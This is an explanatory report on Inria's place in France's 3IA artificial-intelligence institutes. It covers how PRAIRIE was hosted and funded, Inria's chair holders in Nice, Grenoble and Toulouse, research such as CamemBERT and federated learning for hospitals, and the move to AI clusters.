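# Inria's role in France's 3IA institutes, including PRAIRIE, and in the AI clusters that followed

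## What are the 3IA institutes, and how did Inria come to be part of them?

The 3IA institutes (*instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle*) are four French centres for research, training and business partnerships in artificial intelligence, located in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse. The French state selected them in April 2019 and gave each an initial four-year term. They were the main research measure of the national AI strategy, which President Emmanuel Macron announced in 2018. Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, hosted the Paris institute, PRAIRIE, and was a partner in the Nice and Grenoble institutes. Nine university-led IA clusters succeeded the institutes from 2024, and Inria's role changed as a result.

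### Inria and its researchers

Inria is a public body under the ministers for research and industry. The State created it in 1967 to work on computer science, automatic control and applied mathematics, and its mission now includes fundamental research, technology transfer and advice on public policy. It has nine centres, in Bordeaux, Grenoble, Lille, Lyon, Nancy, Paris, Rennes, Saclay and Sophia-Antipolis (near Nice), and nearly all of them carry the name of a local university. The centres are organised into project-teams of ten to twenty researchers and engineers, which Inria's management sets up for four years, renewable up to twelve. Inria had 220 of these teams in December 2022 and shared most of them with universities, engineering schools, other research bodies or companies. These figures come from the *Rapport d’évaluation d’Inria* (2024) by Hcéres, France's evaluation body for research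 and higher education.

Because the teams are shared, an "Inria researcher" may be employed by Inria or by one of its partners. At the end of 2022, 4,742 people worked on Inria's missions. Inria employed 2,805 of them, and its partners employed the other 1,937. Hcéres counted 1,464 permanent researchers in the project-teams, of whom Inria employed 716, slightly less than half. Inria also employed 40% of the 1,559 doctoral students.

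Three of the 3IA institutes' scientific directors could be called "Inria researchers", but two of them came from shared laboratories, and the address of a shared laboratory doesn't show who pays a researcher's salary. CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, listed each director with a laboratory when it announced its part in the institutes in 2019. Nicholas Ayache, in Nice, came from Inria's own centre at Sophia-Antipolis. Jean Ponce, in Paris, came from the computer science department of the École normale supérieure (ENS), which ENS, CNRS and Inria share. Éric Gaussier, in Grenoble, came from a laboratory with four parent bodies, including Inria.

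From here on, "employed by Inria" means on Inria's payroll. "Member of a joint project-team" means someone who works in a team that Inria shares but is employed by another body, usually a university. Belonging to a laboratory that Inria co-runs does not show that a person is either.

### The plan and the call

The idea of a network of institutes came from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. He told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that he began work on a national AI strategy in September 2017 and presented his report in March 2018. On 29 March Macron announced the strategy, with €1.5 billion over his five-year term. The research ministry, MESRI, described the research part of the strategy as a national programme, coordinated by Inria, that would create a network of dedicated institutes.

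The French National Research Agency (ANR) opened the competition in July 2018. *Instituts interdisciplinaires d’intelligence artificielle* (ANR, 2018), the text of the call, announced that the State would back four or five sites. A candidate had to cover three kinds of work: the core of AI, such as machine learning and symbolic reasoning; its integration into fields like robotics, computer vision and language processing; and its application in at least one priority sector, such as health or transport. ANR would not accept a network of scattered laboratories, and wanted each site to bring its teams together on a single campus by a stated date. It also wanted each site to at least double the number of students it trained in AI.

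Each candidate needed a public university or research body as its host institution, which is how Inria could bid in its own name. The host submits the project, signs the partnership agreement with the other members, receives the grant and passes on the partners' shares. It also answers to ANR for changes to the project. Under the call, staff stayed attached to their home institutions rather than becoming employees of the host, and gave half or all of their working time to the institute. Companies could join as partners but could not receive any of the grant.

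The money reaches researchers mainly through chairs, which are fixed-term grants to named researchers for a programme of work. 3IA chairs could be full-time or part-time. The institute proposed each holder, and the international jury had to approve. The funds pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, technical support and equipment. In return, ANR expected holders to teach courses at the partner institutions.

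The Toulouse institute's list of its first chairs covers a range of subjects (ANITI, 2019). On it, Jean-François Bonnefon, a research director at CNRS, has a chair called "Moral AI" to measure how ordinary citizens judge dilemmas like those a driverless car might face. Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at one of the Toulouse universities, has a chair on legal accountability. Neither worked for the institute's host, the federation of the city's universities.

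Under ANR's budget rules, the State would supply at most one third, the public partners at least one third (in cash, equipment or staff time), and companies at least one third. Companies had to commit at least 20% of the budget when the institute applied, with a target of 33% after three years. Part of the state grant co-financed the chairs. The rest matched company contributions after they had been made, up to a ceiling, so an institute that failed to attract industry would also lose state money.

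### The selection

Inria was now a candidate in a programme that it coordinated, but the rules left the choice to others. ANR checked that the files were eligible, and an international jury assessed and ranked them. A steering committee of state representatives, chaired by the research minister, then drew up a list of proposals, from which the Prime Minister chose. Aude Billard, a professor at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne, chaired the jury. Its thirteen members included Michael Jordan, Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell, and none was listed under a French institution.

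Sites had until 28 September 2018 to send a description of at most ten pages, with letters of commitment and the CVs of researchers who intended to apply for chairs. Twelve did so. The State kept four of them on 6 November, according to Inria's 2019 slides, *Programme national de recherche en IA*. ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* shows that the jury gave an A+ to PRAIRIE, which Isabelle Ryl coordinated for Inria in Paris, and to ANITI in Toulouse, and an A to MIAI in Grenoble and 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice.

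The four sites filed full projects by 19 February 2019 and went before the jury on 11 April. On 24 April, the French government announced in *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d’Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019) that all four had received the label, with recommendations on the specialities each should favour. The cut from twelve candidates to four had come the previous November, based on the short files.

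| Institute | Host institution | Main application fields | Chairs | State grant, first term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE (Paris) | Inria | Health, transport, environment | 48 | not itemised |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur (Nice) | Université Côte d'Azur | Health, regional development | 47 | not itemised |
| MIAI (Grenoble) | Université Grenoble Alpes | Health, environment, energy | 31 | not itemised |
| ANITI (Toulouse) | Université fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées | Transport, environment, health | 24 | not itemised |
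| All four | | | 150 | €74.5 million |

The chair numbers come from *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit body, and show the count at one point in time. ANR's report on 2019, *National AI research strategy*, gave a range of 27 to 45 chairs per site, and the institutes' later publicity gave a total of 149. The Cour des comptes' numbers do not include another 43 AI chairs that ANR co-funded through a separate competition, open to researchers outside the institutes.

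The grant figure also comes from ANR, which gives a single sum for the four institutes. It is lower than the €100 million the agency had advertised in the call. In April 2019, the government described its €75 million as a minimum that could be adjusted after a review at two years, and expected public and private partners to bring the total to at least €225 million.

For some sites, the total budget is easier to find than the state's share. Nice's planned four-year budget was €49.5 million and rose to €51.5 million when a business school joined, according to Université Côte d'Azur's *3iA Activity Report 19-21*. Grenoble expected about €65 million, according to a booklet from MIAI Grenoble Alpes. The trade outlet ActuIA later put the four institutes' combined budget at €251.5 million, which would leave about €135 million for Paris and Toulouse. This is only a rough estimate because the budget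 figures are from different dates.

Inria was the only national research body among the four hosts; the other three were universities or groups of universities. It also joined the institutes in Grenoble and Sophia-Antipolis, where it had centres, as a partner. It has no centre in Toulouse, where the remaining institute was based. Its other centres, including Saclay, were in places without a 3IA institute.

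### When did the institutes start?

Sources differ by more than a year on when the institutes started. Université Côte d'Azur's activity report dates the start of the Nice institute to 1 September 2019. Philippe Pradal, the local member of parliament, gave the same date in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, a question to the research minister in April 2023. The agenda in the national research programme's newsletter, PNRIA (2019), lists the inauguration of PRAIRIE, the Paris institute, on 2 October 2019. But the Court of Auditors found that the institutes concluded their funding agreements only in the summer of 2020 and effectively started only in 2021.

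These dates probably refer to different events. In 2019, an institute could already appoint a director, publish a list of chairs and hold a workshop, and PRAIRIE and ANITI held a joint one on robotics that October. But ANR set the schedule for state payments in the funding agreement, and recruiting doctoral students and postdocs would then have taken more months. The timing of the review supports this reading. The government had promised a review after two years, and the jury carried it out in spring 2022, three years after the institutes received their labels but a little under two years after the funding agreements.

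The choice of start date affects how to interpret the institutes' early results. In their first joint review, which Université Côte d'Azur released as a press kit in December 2021 and ActuIA summarised, the institutes claimed 1,471 publications and 454 funded doctoral students and postdocs. If the Court is right about the effective start, many of those papers must have come from research that the chair holders already had under way, and crediting them to the new grants would overstate the grants' effect.

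### Did the jury choose the right sites?

The Court of Auditors counted the institutes among the successes of the strategy's first phase, because they had begun to organise French AI research around a few strong sites. It was less satisfied with how the State chose them. In its view, the jury had given more weight to the intrinsic merits of the projects than to the structural qualities of the institutions behind them, whereas a private investment fund would have done the reverse. The Court said the process may have led the State to pass over major universities such as Paris-Saclay, and may have tied the institutes to research directions that risked going out of date, given how fast the technology was changing and the slow start.

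In 2019 Guillaume Boudy, then head of the government's investment secretariat, explained that the State was concentrating its money on the sites that the jury had found the most advanced and visible, with the most fully developed strategies. His defence of the choice is based on the strength of the sites, as is the Court's own argument.

The text of the call partly supports Boudy. ANR described the first stage as a test of each site's potential. Its eight criteria included the number of researchers of high international standing, their scientific output and the commitments of partners, so the jury did have to consider institutional strength. Other criteria covered the plan's coherence, coverage of AI and budget. But none covered whether a university could sustain a large AI programme after the project ended, so the Court's criticism holds on that point. A candidate's short application for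 a four-year grant is a poor basis for judging long-term capacity.

The omission of Paris-Saclay is harder to assess. It is a major research university, Inria has a centre there, and the State installed Jean Zay, the supercomputer it bought for AI research, on the same campus. But twelve candidates were competing for four or five places, and Paris already had a project with the top grade. The State still gave Paris-Saclay some support, since many of the 43 separate chairs went to three groupings in the Paris region, including DATAIA, the university's AI institute. In a PRAIRIE press release for the institute's inauguration (2019), Ryl promised that PRAIRIE would work with DATAIA. Paris-Saclay did not get its own label until May 2024, when it was among the nine winners of the IA cluster competition, the news agency AEF info reported.

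## How did Inria run PRAIRIE, and what did its researchers do there?

PRAIRIE, the only 3IA institute that Inria hosted, is older than the programme that funded it. Isabelle Ryl, the institute's director, and Jean Ponce, its scientific director, gave its early history in slides for a talk at RIKEN AIP, a Japanese AI research centre. They dated the idea to February 2017 and the first industrial partner to October of that year, five months before Villani's report. This is the founders' own chronology, but it would help explain how the Paris group had a top-graded bid ready within months of the call.

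### A shared institute with one signatory

Five academic institutions founded PRAIRIE: Inria, CNRS, the Institut Pasteur, Université de Paris (now Université Paris Cité) and Université PSL, a group of Paris institutions that includes ENS and Université Paris Dauphine. As host, Inria signed for the grant and passed on the other four's shares.

Université PSL's *Convention ANR PR[AI]RIE-PSAI* (2025) presents the contract for PRAIRIE's successor, which PSL hosts. PSL calls it a "classic" ANR contract. ANR pays on a schedule, and in return the partners must document their spending and their own contributions, and report every year on progress and a set of indicators. Only the coordinating institution signs the contract itself, while the others sign the financial documents and letters of commitment. Inria's agreement for PRAIRIE was probably similar, so Inria would have been responsible to ANR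 for records that four other bodies had to supply.

Inria also provided the institute with services such as communications, finance and human resources. Under the terms of the call, staff remained employed by their home institutions, so not all of them worked for Inria. Adèle Douin, a doctoral student whom PRAIRIE listed under ENS, used machine learning to predict small slips in knitted fabric. Luca Ganassali, listed under both Inria and ENS, studied how to match the nodes of two networks. Ghislain Vaillant, an engineer on the brain-imaging software Clinica, was listed under Université Paris Dauphine but had an email address at the Paris Brain Institute.

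According to Ryl and Ponce, the institute had a steering committee, a management committee, a committee of chair holders and an "affiliate council", presumably for companies and other outside partners. Their slides do not give these bodies' membership or voting rules, so they do not show how much influence Inria had over decisions beyond its administrative work.

### The directors

Ryl came from Inria's management. She spent more than twelve years there in various posts, according to Université PSL's *Isabelle Ryl, AI Advisor to the President*, and coordinated the PRAIRIE bid from Inria's Paris centre. She is now a professor of computer science at PSL and advises the university's president on AI. She also stayed in charge when the host changed, and PRAIRIE lists her as director of the successor institute, which PSL leads with a €75 million award.

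PSL had taken on some of PRAIRIE's public work well before then. Université de Paris' *Inauguration de PRAIRIE* (2019) referred journalists to a press officer at Inria. By December 2021, the contact in Université Côte d'Azur's *Premier bilan du réseau des 3IA* (2021), the four institutes' joint review, was PSL's director of communications. This is a small sign, but it came almost three years before the successor's contract began.

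Ponce researched computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Unlike Ryl, he came from a department that Inria shared with ENS and CNRS, and he also had a post at New York University.

### What companies paid and received

PRAIRIE named sixteen companies as founding members alongside the five academic institutions. Seven were technology companies or their laboratories: Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Nokia Bell Labs and NAVER LABS. PSA Group, Valeo, Faurecia and Uber came from transport, Pfizer and GE Healthcare from health, and SUEZ and Engie from utilities. The last was IDEMIA, which makes identification technology. Half of the sixteen were American or, like DeepMind, belonged to an American group. Institut Pasteur's *Paris-based "PRAIRIE" project selected as an Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence (3IA)*, from the time of the selection, lists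 the drug company Sanofi but not Uber, so the membership was already changing. By 2024 PRAIRIE had 13 industrial partners and six associated ones.

Several companies could jointly give money to the institute to support fundamental research. A company could also contract with a particular researcher, for instance to fund a postdoc or a thesis under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs a doctoral student and the State pays a subsidy. The contracts were a familiar arrangement, but Ryl and Ponce called the gifts a gamble because they had to persuade companies to pay for work with no agreed product and leading academics to spend time on the companies' problems.

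In exchange, companies gained access to the researchers and to each other. PRAIRIE set up working groups of academics and industrial researchers on subjects such as driverless cars and digital health, and its chair holders helped create a course for the French society of automotive engineers. PRAIRIE also planned a public dataset of simultaneous recordings of the driver and the road with three car-industry partners, Forvia (formerly Faurecia), Stellantis (PSA's successor) and Valeo.

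Grégoire Ferré, a senior vice-president at Faurecia, said in the joint review that PRAIRIE had helped the company's teams build their own knowledge. Jean-Luc Beylat, president of Nokia Bell Labs France, praised the concentration of researchers and the growing number of companies. But the institutes chose these testimonials for a press kit, and neither man mentioned a product or a saving. Ryl and Ponce said that the idea of joint gifts had "caught on", but gave no sums, so it is hard to tell whether the gifts were significant compared with the ordinary contracts.

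### Who held the chairs?

At its inauguration, PRAIRIE had 36 full chairs for researchers with an established record in AI and nine "springboard" positions (*tremplins*) for promising younger ones. It had recruited six more junior chairs by the end of 2021, and its website later gave totals of 48 chair holders, 79 doctoral students and 38 postdocs.

Ryl and Ponce described excellence as the main criterion and measured it by past achievement. Among the holders of the 46 chairs they counted, six belonged to the French academies of sciences or engineering, and at least 15 had grants from the European Research Council (ERC). The average h-index was 43, meaning that a typical holder had about 43 papers with at least 43 citations each. People with such records would have published a great deal without PRAIRIE, so the output the institute reports as its own doesn't show how much it added.

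PRAIRIE's totals do not break down chair holders by employer, but at least five were Inria researchers. The table lists four of them alongside some colleagues from other institutions. The fifth is Justine Cassell, a senior researcher at Inria whom PRAIRIE listed as a chair holder and as a speaker on AI's effects on society.

| Researcher | Employer | Subject at PRAIRIE |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Bach | Inria, on secondment | Optimisation methods for machine learning |
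| Alessandro Rudi | Inria | Learning from very large datasets, with statistical guarantees |
| Benoît Sagot | Inria | Language models, translation and language resources |
| Cordelia Schmid | Inria | Computer vision |
| Alexandre d'Aspremont | CNRS | Optimisation and its applications |
| Emmanuel Bacry | CNRS | National health-insurance data on 65 million people |
| Stéphane Mallat | Collège de France | Mathematics of deep neural networks |
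| Florian Yger | Université Paris Dauphine | Trustworthy and interpretable models |

Five out of 48 is a minimum and a poor guide to Inria's true share. A count by employer would also miss people in the project-teams that Inria shares with other bodies. Bach explained in a 2017 profile that his team, SIERRA, is shared by Inria, ENS and CNRS. D'Aspremont is a CNRS research director who works at ENS, so he may well belong to such a team, but his PRAIRIE profile does not name one.

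In his CV, Bach (2025) describes himself as a state mining engineer on secondment to Inria since 2007. The host organization normally pays French civil servants on this kind of secondment, so he counts here as an Inria employee.

PRAIRIE's *Past Chairs* page lists Pierre Gaillard, Florent Krzakala, Ivan Laptev, Eric Letouzé and Josef Sivic. Schmid also held a chair in Grenoble, on visual learning without human labels, from September 2019 to January 2021, according to MIAI Grenoble Alpes. Adding up the institutes' lists of present and past chairs would therefore count her twice.

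### Language models for French

Sagot's team, ALMAnaCH, works on natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. Like PRAIRIE, it existed before the grant. According to Collège de France's *Benoît Sagot*, he joined Inria after his doctorate in 2006, led an earlier team, ALPAGE, jointly with Université Paris-Diderot from 2014 to 2016, and then created ALMAnaCH. PRAIRIE lists languages with little digital text and French in all its forms among his interests.

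The team released CamemBERT, a language model for French, in November 2019, using the architecture of RoBERTa, an English model from Facebook. A model of this type learns by filling in words hidden in a text. It builds a numerical representation of each word in its context rather than chatting or writing essays. Researchers then train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples to do a particular job. The method suits a language like French, for which raw text is plentiful but expert annotation is expensive.

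ALMAnaCH trained CamemBERT on 138 GB of French text. According to PRAIRIE's announcement, the model set a new best result on three standard tasks: labelling parts of speech, identifying grammatical links between words, and finding names of people, places and organisations. It also did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On most of the tasks, it beat both earlier French-only models and multilingual ones. The team took this as evidence for large pretrained models in general.

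PRAIRIE announced CamemBERT less than six weeks after the institute's inauguration, and described it as joint work by Inria and Facebook Research. The institutes had no funding agreements until the summer of 2020, so the state grant can hardly have paid for the original training, though it may have supported later work on the model. CamemBERT is better evidence of what the team could already do when PRAIRIE gave Sagot a chair than of what the institute contributed.

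The link is clearer for OSCAR, a collection of web text in many languages that researchers use to train such models. OSCAR's *Prairie Institute* page lists PRAIRIE as a "funding institute", and Ryl and Ponce presented the September 2021 version, by Sagot and colleagues, among the institute's highlights. They called it the largest multilingual corpus then available. It covered 150 languages, but very unevenly:

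| Language | Text in OSCAR 21.09 |
|---|---|
| English | 3 TB |
| French | 340 GB |
| Slovak | 14 GB |
| Basque | 900 MB |
| Breton | 49 MB |

The French portion of the corpus was about two and a half times the size of CamemBERT's training text. The Breton portion was roughly one seven-thousandth the size of the French, so collecting more of the web helps much less with the small languages that also interest Sagot. Still, a shared corpus is a good use of a chair, because other groups can build on it without collecting and sorting the text again.

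PRAIRIE also funded people in the same field, sometimes jointly with others. Arij Riabi, whose main supervisor was the CamemBERT co-author Djamé Seddah, wrote a thesis between 2021 and 2024 on detecting radical content in several languages, with funding from PRAIRIE and another project, Counter. Seddah and Sagot together supervise Wissam Antoun, who works on detecting machine-written text and on language models with hidden backdoors, meaning behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Counter and the interior ministry, rather than PRAIRIE, fund his doctorate.

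### Objects, videos and planets

Annotation is also a problem in computer vision, where researchers usually train a system on images in which people have marked every object. One widely used set, MS COCO, has 328,000 images and covers 91 categories. Ponce and his colleagues wanted systems that could find objects in a collection of images without these labels.

Their project began in 2015, four years before PRAIRIE opened, with a method that relied on rules of thumb. A 2019 version used combinatorial optimisation to look for the best set of matches among many possible ones. By 2021 they had recast the search as a ranking problem and could apply their method to 1.7 million images, about five times as many as in MS COCO. Huy Vo did much of this work in a CIFRE thesis with Valeo, one of PRAIRIE's founding companies, so the project is an example of the contracts described above.

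Schmid, who held one of the Inria chairs, worked with Ponce and Guillaume Le Moing on a related form of learning without labels. They trained a model to predict how a video continues from its first four frames. The correct answer is the rest of the video, so no one has to annotate it.

Ponce also joined astronomers in a search for planets around other stars. A star's light leaves bright speckles on a telescope image, and a faint planet can disappear among them. The group used a series of images from the Very Large Telescope in Chile, taken while the field of view rotated around the star. A planet moves predictably from one image to the next, while the speckles stay roughly in place. The method, Deep PACO, first removes the statistical pattern of the speckles, then rotates the images so that any planet lines up. A neural network trained on known examples then looks for the planet's signal.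 Ryl and Ponce showed results on synthetic data and on real images of the star HD 95086, and credited the work to PRAIRIE, the Grenoble institute, CNRS and the Paris and Lyon observatories.

### Who can take credit for a paper?

Most of these results had more than one funder. In a typical acknowledgement at the end of the slides, Ponce thanks both a Louis Vuitton chair at ENS and the State's grant to PRAIRIE for supporting the work "in part", without giving either one's share. Contracts can also require such acknowledgements. PSL lists mentioning the grant among the obligations in the agreement for PRAIRIE's successor. If PRAIRIE's agreement had the same clause, researchers would have had to name the institute whether it had paid for a whole thesis or one piece of equipment.

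Inria would have paid Sagot's salary with or without a 3IA institute. But ANR's budget rules allowed the public partners to count staff time towards their third of the costs, so the same salary can appear both as Inria's ordinary spending and as part of PRAIRIE's budget. Inria and PRAIRIE could each claim the resulting paper in good faith, and so could ENS or CNRS if it came from a joint team.

PRAIRIE can most convincingly claim credit for the work of people its money brought in. If a chair paid for a doctoral student, the thesis probably would not have existed in that form without PRAIRIE, so the institute deserves a good part of the credit. The case is much weaker when the only connection is that a senior author held a chair, especially for papers from 2019 and 2020. Most of the work described here falls between these two cases. The exoplanet project could also appear in the publication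 lists of both the Paris and Grenoble institutes, and a national total would then count it twice unless someone had removed the duplicates.

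## What did Inria contribute in Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse?

Inria's contribution to the three institutes it did not host depended largely on whether it already had researchers in the city. The contribution was large in Nice, real but hard to measure in Grenoble, and close to zero in Toulouse.

### Nice: a partner with much of the science

Université Côte d'Azur coordinated the Nice institute, and Inria was a partner alongside CNRS, the medical research institute Inserm, the engineering school EURECOM and, from December 2021, SKEMA Business School. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Governance and budget* describes a steering committee where the partners' representatives meet every two weeks. Inria therefore had a regular say in the institute but did not control it. A smaller executive committee, made up of the director, the scientific director and their deputies, makes the decisions, though it must consult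 the partners.

Inria also had some influence over the host, Université Côte d'Azur. In July 2021 the university's board approved a wider partnership with Inria, by 26 votes with seven abstentions. The agreement, in the university's *Délibération n° 2021-082* (2021), describes the 3IA bid as a joint one and notes that Inria already had a representative on the board. It renamed Inria's local centre after the university and gave the 3IA director a seat on the committee that monitors the partnership. Inria and the university also agreed to coordinate their separate schemes for helping start-ups and lending engineers to companies, including those of the 3IA institute.

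The most important Inria employee at 3IA Côte d'Azur was Nicholas Ayache, its scientific director from 2019 to 2025. He leads EPIONE, an Inria project-team that builds computer models of individual patients from medical images and other data. He chaired the institute's scientific council, which advises on the research programme and reviews candidates for chairs, doctorates and postdocs. Ayache also held a chair. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *The institute* lists five Inria researchers among the council's 13 academic members. An international jury of five outsiders ranks the applications for chairs, which helps guard against Inria choosing its own people.

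Jean-Marc Gambaudo was the institute's first director. According to ActuIA, his successor, Charles Bouveyron, is a professor of statistics at the university and heads MAASAI, a project-team that the university shares with Inria. He is not an Inria employee.

### Chairs and students in Nice

At least 14 of 3IA Côte d'Azur's early chair holders worked for Inria. That is a little under 40% of the 36 local researchers who took up chairs between 2019 and 2022 and whose employers the institute names. The count draws on the institute's *Chairs* page on core AI, its companion page on smart spaces, *Former 3IA Axis 1 Chairs*, and *AI for integrative computational medicine* from the 2019–21 activity report. It leaves out holders based abroad and "affiliate" chairs tied to a company.

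| Field | Inria chair holders | Local holders with a known employer |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI | Boissonnat, Gandon, Lorenzi, Mattei, Neglia, Pennec | 17 |
| Medicine | Ayache, Brémond, Delingette, Deriche, Merlet, Sermesant | 10 |
| Smart territories | Alliez, Goatin | 8 |
| Biology | none found | 1 |

The true number is probably higher. Frédéric Cazals and Philippe Martinet also held chairs, and although the institute's list did not give an employer for either man, it placed the young researchers they supervised under Inria.

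Inria was strongest in medicine, where it employed six of the first seven chair holders. Maxime Sermesant built models of the heart that combine machine learning with its known physics, and Hervé Delingette looked for signs in scans and biological data that would help doctors plan lung cancer treatment. Companies spent most of their money on two other fields, core AI and smart territories, where Inria held a smaller share of the chairs. Université Côte d'Azur reported that these two fields together generated 84% of the institute's research contracts.

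3IA Côte d'Azur paid chair holders a bonus and spent much of the state grant on their doctoral students and postdocs, so the list of these young researchers is a better guide to where the money went than the list of chairs. The institute's *Appendix • Research unit partners of the project* lists 45 doctoral students and 17 postdocs. Just over a third of them, 15 students and seven postdocs, are listed under Inria alone. Four more belonged to MAASAI, the shared team.

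The public partners were to provide €19.5 million of their own money towards the institute's €51.5 million budget, and the State and companies €16 million each. The institute did not publish how much of the €19.5 million was to come from Inria.

### Training a model without moving patient records

One of the Inria chairs in Nice went to Marco Lorenzi, who works on machine learning for hospital data. A model trained on data from several hospitals draws on more patients, and more kinds of patient, than one trained at a single hospital. But hospitals have good legal and ethical reasons not to send their records to a central database. Lorenzi's project, Fed-BioMed, uses federated learning, which sends the model to each hospital for training so that the records can stay there.

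In the standard version, a coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called parameters. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients for a while and sends back the changed parameters. The coordinator then averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients:

new parameter = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here n is a hospital's number of patients and w is the value it sent back. Suppose three hospitals have 600, 300 and 100 patients, and return values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 for one parameter. The new value is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.44. The coordinator does this for every parameter, sends out the updated model and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

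This does not fully protect privacy, because someone who studies the returned parameters can sometimes work out facts about the patients behind them, especially when a hospital has few. The hospitals can mask their updates so that the coordinator sees only the total, or add random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Lorenzi's doctoral student Riccardo Taiello worked on data security in this kind of collaboration, and Melek Önen of EURECOM held a separate chair on cryptographic methods for private machine learning. Hospitals also differ in their scanners and patients, so their updates may change the model in conflicting ways.

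In its 2019–21 report, the institute described a test of Fed-BioMed under way on PET scans, which show chemical activity in the body, using a local hospital's own computers. Olivier Humbert, a doctor who held a chair for the university, provided the medical expertise. The institute didn't report the number of patients or the accuracy. A trial at one hospital can show that the software works within a hospital's security rules, which are a serious obstacle in practice, but not whether federated training produces a better model. To test that, researchers would need to compare the shared model with one that each hospital trains alone and, where the law allows, with one trained on all the records together. Sébastien Ourselin of King's College London, who held an international chair in Nice, was studying how to extend the system to large trials in several countries.

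### Grenoble: a partner that is hard to count

Inria had the same formal position in Grenoble as in Nice. The four institutes' joint review, released by Université Côte d'Azur, lists Inria among MIAI's partners, along with CNRS, Inserm, the atomic energy commission CEA, an engineering school, a business school and the city's university hospital. MIAI's scientific director, Éric Gaussier, came from a laboratory that Inria co-runs, but this does not show that Inria employed him.

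Inria's share of the chairs is harder to establish. MIAI Grenoble Alpes lists 32 chairs that began in September 2019, one more than the Court of Auditors counted. The list gives each holder's name, subject and dates, but no employer. Half of the chairs had two holders, who could come from different institutions. MIAI printed employers beside the names only in its later cluster phase.

Cordelia Schmid is the one holder whose Inria post is clear from PRAIRIE's own listing. Several others are well known as Inria researchers, which would bring the number of Inria chairs to at least five:

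- Julien Mairal, on machine learning that needs less data
- Jérôme Euzenat, on how knowledge passes between agents and changes
- Edmond Boyer, on three-dimensional vision
- Xavier Alameda-Pineda and Radu Horaud, jointly, on robots that combine sight and hearing

MIAI's list can't confirm this figure, and five is likely to be too low.

The same difficulty affects the results. Ryl and Ponce credited the search for planets around other stars partly to MIAI, but did not separate the work done in Grenoble from that done in Paris or Lyon. Companies were no more specific. Claude Le Pape-Gardeux of Schneider Electric said in the joint review that discussions at MIAI had persuaded his company to start long-term work with the university's teams, on subjects such as analysing regulations automatically. Those teams could well include some of Inria's, since Inria shares many of its teams with universities.

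MIAI and PRAIRIE have held a joint summer school every year since 2019, with places for more than 200 students chosen from several hundred applicants. In 2021 it had 300 participants of 52 nationalities.

### Toulouse: an institute without Inria

Inria does not appear to have been a member of ANITI. ANITI (2022) counted 13 academic members, and those it names include the city's universities and engineering schools, the agricultural research institute INRAE and the aerospace laboratory ONERA, but not Inria. The University of Toulouse's broader list of more than 50 partners includes Inserm and INRAE's predecessor, but not Inria either. This is consistent with Inria having no centre in the city. Université de Toulouse's *Signature de la convention d'entente stratégique* (2025), on the university's agreement with the site's seven national research bodies, does not list Inria among them.

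None of the first 24 chair holders came from Inria either. ANITI's *Institut 3iA* (2019) gives an affiliation for each:

| Affiliation | Chairs |
|---|---|
| CNRS | 9 |
| Toulouse universities and Toulouse INP | 7 |
| Universities abroad | 4 |
| Other French research bodies and schools | 4 |
| Inria | 0 |

The research subjects in Toulouse were close to Inria's own. Jean-Bernard Lasserre worked on optimisation for machine learning, and Nicolas Mansard on calculating a robot's movements in real time by adapting movements worked out in advance. Both belonged to LAAS, a CNRS laboratory that supplied four of the 24 chairs. CNRS thus played much of the role in Toulouse that Inria played in Nice. The scientific director, Nicholas Asher, also came from a laboratory that did not have Inria as a parent institution.

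Inria had only indirect links to ANITI, the Toulouse institute, and they gave it neither a seat nor a research team there. Inria coordinated the national programme to which ANITI belonged, and the institute it hosted in Paris organised a robotics workshop with ANITI. More recently, ANITI has advertised chairs under the "Choose France for Science INRIA initiative", a recruitment scheme.

| | Nice | Grenoble | Toulouse |
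|---|---|---|---|
| Inria's formal status | Partner | Partner | Not a named member |
| Senior posts held by Inria employees | Scientific director, 2019–2025 | None confirmed | None found |
| Senior posts held through shared teams or laboratories | Director (Bouveyron) | Scientific director (Gaussier) | None found |
| Chairs held by Inria employees | At least 14 of 36 with a known employer | One confirmed, probably at least five of 32 | None of 24 |
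| What public lists leave out | Inria's share of the partners' money; some employers | Chair holders' employers; Inria's spending | Employers of later chair holders |

### What the four institutes produced together

ANITI gives totals for the whole network: 149 chairs, more than 550 academic researchers, 450 doctoral students, 170 industrial partners and 14,000 people trained in AI each year. Inria's estimates are close, with more than 500 researchers, nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and over 13,000 people trained a year. The two sets of figures may date from different times. They may also label categories differently, since the 2021 joint review counted 454 doctoral students and postdocs together, almost the same as ANITI's 450 doctoral students alone.

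These numbers cover four institutes, including the one in Toulouse, which did not include Inria. By the end of 2021, Toulouse had almost 3,400 students in AI courses, about a quarter of the network's later annual total. Even in the other three cities, universities enrolled the students and awarded the degrees, and an Inria researcher might have taught anything from one lecture to a whole course. Inria's share of the researchers is also hard to determine, because the count includes people on several payrolls, many of whom gave only part of their time and had worked in the same laboratories before 2019.

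The Cour des comptes found that all the 3IA institutes together had proposed six start-up projects, half of which were created, but 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Smart Territories* claims twelve start-ups for Nice alone. The Nice figure may include firms supported by its programme for young AI companies as well as those that came out of its research.

The best available measure of Inria's share is still the Nice list of students and postdocs, where Inria accounts for just over a third. That figure shouldn't be applied to the whole network, because Toulouse would lower the average, Paris might raise it, and Grenoble has no comparable list.

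## What changed for Inria when the AI clusters replaced the 3IA institutes?

When the AI clusters replaced the 3IA institutes, Inria stopped hosting the Paris site and became one of several partners there. Its national role grew because the State asked it to steer the cluster programme and to coordinate AI training as well as research. Inria therefore helps oversee sites where its own researchers work.

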